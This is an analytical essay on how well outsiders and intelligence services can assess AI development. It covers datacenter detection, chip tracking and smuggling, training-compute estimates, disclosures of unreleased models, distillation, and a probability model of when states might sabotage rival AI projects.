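To score a judgment, a researcher needs to know the right answer. Anyone could look up NATO's defence spending, and the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months, but an analyst who judges whether a rival intends to finish a bomb may wait decades for the answer or never get it. The training with the best experimental support relies on showing people how often they, or people like them, have been wrong, which is hardest to do for the estimates that matter most.

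Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the participants either. In the tribe task, they could assume the captive had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel's informants were sometimes unreliable, but each came with a reliability rating, whereas nobody had properly checked Curveball. The Indian crews at Pokhran removed the signs American analysts looked for, so even a perfectly calibrated analyst could have judged the remaining signs and still been wrong.

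Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on real problems, which are messier than their task. That is plausible but untested. The American government's handbook recommends the technique for large amounts of evidence, so its grid may add little in a task with twelve clues and exact percentages. Real analysts also work in teams, which can correct their members' errors or make them worse.

The gap between the experiments and real decisions may be even wider for leaders than for analysts. The officials who considered the hostage rescue had no policy to defend and no reputation at stake. Vice President Cheney had both when he dismissed the nuclear inspectors' findings on Iraq in March 2003, and a probability stated as a percentage might not have changed his mind.

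## What outsiders have been able to learn about AI development

The experiments on analysts worked because the researchers knew the right answers. A few of the estimates that outsiders publish about AI companies can be checked in a similar way, because the companies later happen to release some of the real figures. Outsiders have done best with large buildings and worst with models that a company has trained but not released.

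### Datacenters

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a map of the world's largest AI datacenters. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose chips and other computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find large AI datacenters. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database, then look for it in satellite images. A large AI datacenter has cooling equipment around it or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, and few warehouses or factories have all of these. In the United States, the builders usually need air-quality permits for the generators, and the applications often give the generators' number and power.

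A site's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its chips draw, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that must be removed. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, measures the fans and applies a formula based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat according to the formula. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

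Most checks are less reliable than that. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as double the estimate or as little as half. In practice, the estimates have been between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference figures, and Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But its staff tuned the formula to those reference figures, so it may do somewhat worse on new sites. The formula also fails if they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have missed a less extreme error. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

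Power is also an imperfect guide to compute, meaning the chips and computing time available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws the most power of any on the map, 1,037 megawatts, and has about 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 megawatts but has about 1.1 million, because its chips deliver nearly 50 percent more performance per megawatt. Where Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner is thought to have bought recently. This method works for Google but would be close to guesswork for a secretive government.

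It is harder still to tell who uses a site and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". Cooling towers look the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to tell these two uses apart before they sabotage anything.

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of over 500 systems, covered only 10 to 20 percent. This is fast progress for people working mainly from public sources, and a government with its own satellites and agents should do better. But most of the sites on the map are American, and their owners announce them and file permits, which a covert project would not do.

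### Hidden sites and missing chips

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared datacenters easily. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how far this holds for smaller sites in *How to Catch a GPU*. The table combines their findings on cooling equipment with the datacenter counts they cite.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found | Datacenters worldwide of at least this power |
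|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers | Rarely on buildings this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere in between |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers at such a site looks odd. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise datacenters in satellite pictures, and in its test it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The test was very small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find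 smaller sites.

The counts matter because each innocent site is a possible false alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of datacenters above 10 megawatts at about 500, which is within the range in the table. An intelligence service could examine 500 or even 1,300 buildings one by one, but it would struggle with 20,000. If 20 of those 20,000 hid a secret project and a method wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones. The table leaves out buildings other than datacenters that use a lot of power day and night, such as the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified in the United States.

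All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they admit that concealment has been little studied. The state could also split its chips among many sites. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so each of 20 equal sites would draw about 6.5 megawatts, less than any site that Clymer's program found. Training a model across many sites is less efficient, but the methods are improving.

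For these reasons, and because only a few companies make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and datacenters are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which makes the research harder to detect than past weapons programs.

Public records already show who owns most frontier AI chips, though knowing the owner doesn't establish where a chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of those 3.4 million could also be traced, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough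 upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Because of chip smuggling, outsiders know even the total compute of China, the main rival, only to within a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support only the bottom of that range, nearly 300,000. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Since that lower figure equals about a quarter of what China got legally or made itself, China's total could be anywhere from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

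### How much a state could hide from inspectors

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write some of the scenario, says the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in datacenters too large to hide, and the two countries could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC.

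The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out its side competently. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, or about 0.25 percent.

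Alexander's conclusion that the Americans could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips doesn't follow. If China has a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4 percent of the world's total is 14 percent of China's.

Even the group's range may be optimistic. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate are about 3 percent of Koopmanschap and Barten's world total, and smugglers got them past officials who were trying to stop them. Inspectors could find some of those chips later if China agreed to let the inspectors in. But the group's range depends on such an agreement, under which both governments would open their sales records, put auditors in the chip factories and let the other side inspect their datacenters. Espionage alone would presumably find less. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence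 agencies "develop and operationalize" ways of monitoring AI compute without the other side's help, which suggests the think tank doesn't believe they have good ones yet.

According to Alexander, the group expects that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, which outsiders had recently been misjudging.

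### Training compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less.

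In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had put the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He works partly from Anthropic's prices. Bigger models cost more to run, so he estimates a model's size from its price and a guess at the profit margin, then estimates the amount of training from the size. After the disclosure, he changed his guesses about how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips and how much text it trains on. He cut his estimate from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000, and now thinks he was wrong by a factor of two in hardware terms. Part of the apparent gap arose because he had been counting operations at a lower precision.

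His estimate relied on the published prices of a company that sells its models to anyone, and a covert project would have no such prices.

An analyst who overestimates the compute needed for a dangerous model could dismiss a small hidden cluster, much as American analysts dismissed the calcium evidence before the Soviet test of 1949. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s, around the smallest site that satellites reliably find, would reach 10^26 operations in under ten months. Scher and colleagues estimated for their draft treaty that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, the same site could train an equally capable model a year later in a little over three months.

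Other commenters concluded that covert projects are easier than *Plan A* assumed, so a pause in AI development could not safely last as long. Nesov was less alarmed because Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, and the strongest ones may have taken more computation. His earlier estimate was off, and only Anthropic can check his new guess that Claude Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. He also guesses that with the better methods of 2026, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it.

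AI companies usually keep training compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss some capable ones. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

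### DeepSeek and the gap between China and the United States

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, so a released model should be much easier to assess than a hidden datacenter. Even so, a released Chinese model caused a shock in January 2025.

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January and reported that it performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading model for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, apparently because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips than expected. President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

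Most of what alarmed the investors was already public. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In late December it published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, which put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek noted in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of the whole effort. Researchers who read such reports had a month's notice of the cost and two months' notice of the reasoning model. The case is more like India in 1998, when the BJP had stated its intention in its manifesto, than like Biopreparat. Outsiders could not learn from the published reports how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

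American agencies have not published what, if anything, they told policymakers about DeepSeek before January 2025. Investors' surprise is not evidence that the agencies were surprised, so it would be premature to count DeepSeek as an intelligence failure.

In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind American ones. It compared them by Elo rating, a scoring system also used in chess. In late 2026 the best Chinese models that anyone could download were still some months behind the best American models on sale.

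That is a reasonably firm finding about released models. Comparing all the models the two countries' laboratories have, including unreleased ones, is much harder. A company that publishes its model as soon as it is ready will look closer to the lead than one that holds its best model back for months, and outsiders mostly don't know how long each company waits. They also can't infer the gap from chips, because China's total is so uncertain, and compute has turned out to be less closely tied to capability than they thought.

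### Models that nobody outside has used

Kaplan's article gave a rare look at what a company keeps private. He published a chart of Anthropic's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). The chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 机器之心, noted that the November model also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's measure of general ability. Fable 5.2 was the strongest model Anthropic had released, and it was less than a month old at the time.

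OpenAI published its own pretraining loss figures on 22 November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Rivals and governments could test the models that OpenAI released in the nine months between February and the publication of the figures, but the change in the underlying trend became public only because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

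Even these charts leave a lot out. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. As Kaplan points out, the measure also doesn't cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write software. A laboratory could improve greatly at that stage with no change in its loss.

The public learned of a much more consequential hidden capability on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest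 American standards. They plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research.

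Before that statement, the clearest public sign had come on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to the new standards. A careful foreign analyst could have guessed from this that someone had made a discovery, but not that AI models had made it or whose models they were. Satellite images would not have helped, because a datacenter looks the same whatever new abilities its models have. A foreign intelligence service with an agent inside either company might have known earlier, but there is no public evidence of whether any did.

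Two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, so a third with equally strong models could probably make them too. The companies seem to agree, since they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They evidently don't know whether anyone in China has already made these discoveries.

Even a foreign intelligence service that stole an unreleased model might misjudge its capabilities. METR, which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

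## Where AI development resembles a weapons program and where it does not

An unreleased AI model is probably as hard to assess from outside as a hidden bomb project. AI development is otherwise far more open than any weapons program, because companies sell what they build, publish some of their research and compete for the same staff. A government therefore has good evidence of the size of a rival's effort, but much less evidence of how close the rival is to something dangerous.

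### Chips and uranium

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, which only a few companies make. The chips are probably easier to count than fissile material, because sales records exist for most of the world's AI chips, whereas American analysts had to guess at Soviet uranium deposits from prewar surveys.

Counting a rival's chips reveals less about its AI than counting its fissile material reveals about its bombs. A first bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of plutonium, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A country can also use chips abroad. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on datacenters in Southeast Asia, so a perfect count of the chips in China would miss some of China's compute.

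Research on better AI methods needs surprisingly little hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

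### Tests and thresholds

The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb from fallout on filter papers. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, no comparable signal is likely to mark the arrival of superintelligence, and governments may recognise it only gradually.

A released model is in one way better evidence than an explosion, because anyone can ask it questions, whereas experts still disagreed about India's hydrogen bomb after the test. But a company chooses when to release a model. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It published some figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

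Nobody has agreed on which AI capability would be equivalent to a working bomb. Hendrycks has given thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that companies will approach that line in small steps, none of which clearly crosses it. MIRI adds that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. It also argues that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, and that better tools can make a model more capable after testing.

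Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits that companies could at least measure. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and no company would pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A foreign intelligence service would also have to trust the company's figures or steal them.

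The evaluation group METR has examined an AI company more closely than most spies could. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

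METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

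In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had passed the company's early warning threshold. Stalin knew whether he had a bomb, but a spy who copied all of Anthropic's files on the threshold question might learn mainly that the company's researchers were unsure of the answer.

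### What a measurement error is worth in months

Weapons estimates usually predict when a rival will have a weapon. If an estimate of a rival's AI also predicts a date, an error about the rival's chips or methods matters to the extent that it shifts that date. How far it shifts the date depends on how fast AI methods improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

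*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share the same methods, so comparing the larger ones with the smaller ones gives *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

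Suppose analysts think a covert project has 10,000 chips when it has 20,000. The project can train a model today that they would not expect until better methods had halved the compute required. If methods become six times more efficient each year, that takes about 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). If analysts instead underrate the project's methods by a factor of three, their date is about 7 months too late (12 × ln 3 / ln 6). If they make both mistakes, the errors multiply to a factor of six and their date is a year too late.

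The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of four a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found slower progress between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halving about every eight months.

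| Yearly fall in compute needed | Twofold error | Threefold error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 6 times (average of the three families) | 4.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 2.8 months | 4.4 months |

Methods may not improve smoothly either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that most language models now use. If a rival found another improvement that large, an estimate based on the average rate of progress would be badly wrong.

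The CIA's most probable date for the Soviet bomb was off by almost four years. An error of 4.6 months is much smaller, but it could still matter in AI, because Ho, Denain and colleagues think the leading companies are probably only a few months apart. A twofold error, about the size of the one Vladimir Nesov made about Anthropic's training compute, could be enough to get the order of the leaders wrong.

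If analysts underestimate a project's compute, faster progress in methods reduces the resulting error in months, but it reduces the time left to act by the same proportion. Suppose a project appears to have a tenth of the compute it needs for a dangerous capability. If its methods become six times as efficient each year, it will need about 15 months to close the gap through better methods alone. If it secretly has twice the compute, it will need about 11, or roughly 30 percent less time. The reduction would be the same at any other rate of progress.

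Analysts also have less time to notice a mistake. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. Detection took two to three months under realistic conditions, and when the pace had not changed, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. On real data, it showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just below their threshold of two. The method also needs published test scores, which a secret project would not supply.

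An outsider could make much more accurate estimates with a company's cooperation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job they run on their chips, and argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. At the sixfold rate, a 6 percent error equals about 12 days of growth. The audits would cover only compute that the auditors knew about, so the larger errors would still apply to hidden sites.

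### Companies with nothing to disguise

Many of Biopreparat's sites made real medicines, which gave their weapons work a cover. An AI company doesn't need a cover, because the model it sells as a programming assistant may be the same one that could speed up AI research. In this respect AI is even harder to assess than biology, since the dangerous work might be part of the company's ordinary business.

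Intelligence services have often been wrong about whether a government wanted a weapon, but the intentions of AI companies are easier to judge. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), all the major American AI companies have said that they want to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, while the leading Chinese ones speak of their country leading the world in AI by 2030. But what a government would do with such a system is as hard to judge as it was with the bomb.

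Commercial competition also gives each side something to study. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download their models, so American analysts can examine them directly. The best American models are mostly available only as a service, but the AI Frontiers commentary describes security at American companies as "shockingly lax". According to the commentary, Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. Scher also doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. China can probably find out more easily what American companies are working on, but the United States can more easily test finished Chinese models.

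American and Chinese companies sometimes share datacenters, whereas an Iraqi engineer could hardly have rented space in an American weapons plant. Shah and Feldman write that more than 90 percent of the world's public datacenters rent space to several companies at once, and that a tenant or maintenance contractor could plant a device near a competitor's servers. They give no example of anyone doing this, and the largest training sites usually have a single owner.

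Published research helps officials only if someone passes it on to them. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek's model, according to a Cipher Brief article that AI Frontiers quotes, although the company had published much of what they needed to know. Companies can also stop publishing. No government can stop a plutonium reactor from giving off heat, but one that took over its leading AI laboratories could end most of this openness within weeks.

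### People who know things

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. Many of them have worked for more than one AI company, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whereas a nuclear weapons scientist who went to work for the other side was a defector. Scher notes that the secrets of AI training are often small pieces of knowledge, and a researcher who changes jobs can hardly forget them.

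Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, thinks this makes AI a good target for traditional spying. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), he argues that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work because of what AI might do to the world. Some would respond to the usual appeal to help the West beat China. Others care more about the danger to humanity, and he would have case officers tell them that only the United States can be trusted to develop AI carefully. He also expects AI to make technical spying cheap for everyone, which would make a well-placed human source a bigger advantage.

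Mulligan describes what spies ought to do but doesn't report how well it has worked, and he gives several reasons for caution. A case officer without training in AI might hear something important and not recognise it. Cameras and drones that use AI will make secret meetings more dangerous. Language models can also help a fabricator invent a consistent and technically plausible story. This last problem seems the most serious, because technical plausibility was most of what analysts had to go on when they believed Curveball, and a fabricator today wouldn't need to be an engineer, as he was, to achieve it.

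Human sources may also become scarce as AI systems take over more of the research. Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources is worth less overall when fewer people have access to the secrets. Scher expects that a covert project will need only compute once AI can do the research itself. AI models do not defect or talk to friends about their work, as human researchers can. Mulligan's argument is therefore strongest for the companies of 2026, which still depend on human researchers, and becomes weakest for the automated project that Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to detect.

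### Theft that informs and transfers

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, so a spy who copies the file to find out what the model can do also acquires the model. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. By contrast, when an Israeli source photographed the inside of Syria's reactor, Israel learned what the building was but did not gain a reactor. Even Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets details of the American bomb, saved them only a year or two, because they still had to make the plutonium.

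A government that discovers such a theft can't easily tell whether the thief wanted to watch its progress or overtake it. The AI Frontiers commentary makes a similar point about spying for MAIM in general, and warns that such spying could raise tensions. Discovering the theft would also give the victim reason to close the gaps in its security, which would leave both sides knowing less about each other.

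A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. In distillation, developers send a model large numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had made millions of requests since late 2024 or earlier, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers to get around regional restrictions and hide who was asking.

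Some of the details are doubtful, since the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025. The main charge could still be right. The agencies say that distillation considerably shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it had copied. If so, an analyst who estimated Chinese progress from chips and counted only DeepSeek's own compute would expect a weaker model than the one it built.

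Distillation also exposes the company doing the copying. The agencies could name which American models each Chinese company had used and which skills it was after, such as software engineering or step-by-step reasoning. Some of this information presumably came from the American companies' records of requests. The agencies advise those companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers would give the copiers worse training data and might also lead them to misjudge what the American models can do.

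### Which case is the closest match

The Soviet bomb program is probably the closest match for the competition between the United States and China in late 2026. Each government knows that the other has a large AI program but is unsure how far along it is. In 1949 American analysts discounted good evidence of Soviet progress because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium ore, and they gave too little weight to what Soviet spies had learned from the Americans. An analyst who assumed that a shortage of chips must keep Chinese companies well behind, and who ignored what those companies can learn by distilling American models, would make much the same mistake. A Soviet test revealed the CIA's error within weeks, but an AI project might never produce such a test.

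Biopreparat would become the better comparison if states agreed to halt AI development, or seriously threatened to attack it, because a government that wanted to continue would have a reason to conceal its work. It could do the work inside a legitimate industry, using equipment with ordinary uses, and would not need a visible test. The West learned how large Biopreparat was mainly from two defectors among its tens of thousands of employees, and a small automated project might not have any defectors.

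The Iraq case differs from AI development because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program, while the United States and China are building advanced AI. It is more useful for understanding how a government might misread a particular piece of evidence. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a hypothetical in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. China would buy the chips in either case, just as Iraq would have wanted aluminum tubes for its rockets with or without a nuclear program.

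## How accurate intelligence must be to support a threat of sabotage

A government that saw a rival stockpiling chips would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough to justify sabotage. The answer depends on how often its intelligence service makes mistakes, how common forbidden projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Nobody knows these figures for AI, so most of the numbers below are invented, but they show which errors matter most.

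### What an alarm is worth

Let *p* be the chance, before any evidence comes in, that a rival has a forbidden AI project. Let *d* be the chance that an intelligence service raises an alarm if the project exists, and *f* the chance that it raises one if the project doesn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose 10 percent of rivals have a forbidden project (*p*), and the intelligence service detects 80 percent of those projects (*d*) but raises a false alarm about 10 percent of innocent rivals (*f*). Among 1,000 rivals, the service would detect 80 of the 100 forbidden projects and raise false alarms about 90 of the 900 innocent rivals. Only 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47 percent, would be correct.

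If the service had a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it would wrongly accuse only 18 rivals, and 82 percent of its alarms would be correct. Finding more of the real projects helps much less. If the service found 90 percent of them but still had a false alarm rate of 10 percent, half its alarms would be wrong.

The 80 and 10 percent rates are close to what American analysts achieved in Miller's data from 1960 to 1966. Most of the countries they judged were fairly open, so an intelligence service looking for a covert AI project would probably do worse.

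Successful deterrence would also make alarms less reliable. If the threat of sabotage cut the share of rivals with forbidden projects from 10 percent to 2 percent and the service's error rates stayed the same, only 14 percent of its alarms would be correct.

### When a state would strike

Let *C*_false be the cost of attacking an innocent project and *C*_miss the cost of sparing a guilty one. If the state believes with probability *b* that the project is guilty, it expects to lose (1 − *b*) × *C*_false by attacking and *b* × *C*_miss by holding back. Attacking is the better choice when

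*b* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold for attacking is a 1/11 chance of a forbidden project, or about 9 percent. A state following this rule would attack on an alarm that was probably false. With a 10 percent prior, it would attack even before its intelligence service had looked. If the service looked and raised no alarm, the chance of a forbidden project would fall to 2.4 percent and the state would hold back. But if a miss were more than about 40 times as bad as a mistaken attack, 2.4 percent would still exceed the threshold, and the state would attack whatever its service reported.

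Hendrycks and colleagues think that a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival, so a ratio of 40 is plausible on their view. High stakes therefore favor striking on weak evidence.

The formula assumes, however, that attacking a guilty project does the attacker no harm and always works. Suppose that an attack harms the attacker by *C*_false whatever it hits, because the victim retaliates either way, and that it prevents only a share *s* of the harm from a miss. The state should then attack only if *b* exceeds *C*_false / (*s* × *C*_miss). With a miss still ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent if the attack prevents all the harm, 20 percent if it prevents half and 50 percent if it prevents a fifth. If it prevents only a tenth, the state would break even only if it were certain the project was guilty. Past attacks have ranged from Israel's apparently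 lasting success in Syria to the 1991 campaign that missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites.

### What the rival would do

If every alarm brings an attack, a rival has to compare the risk of cheating with the risk of complying. Let *L* be its loss when attacked and *G* its gain from a forbidden project that nobody detects. By cheating it can expect to receive (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. By complying it can expect to lose *fL*, since it may be attacked anyway. It therefore complies only if

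(*d* − *f*) × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

The table shows how large the loss must be, compared with the gain, for the threat to work.

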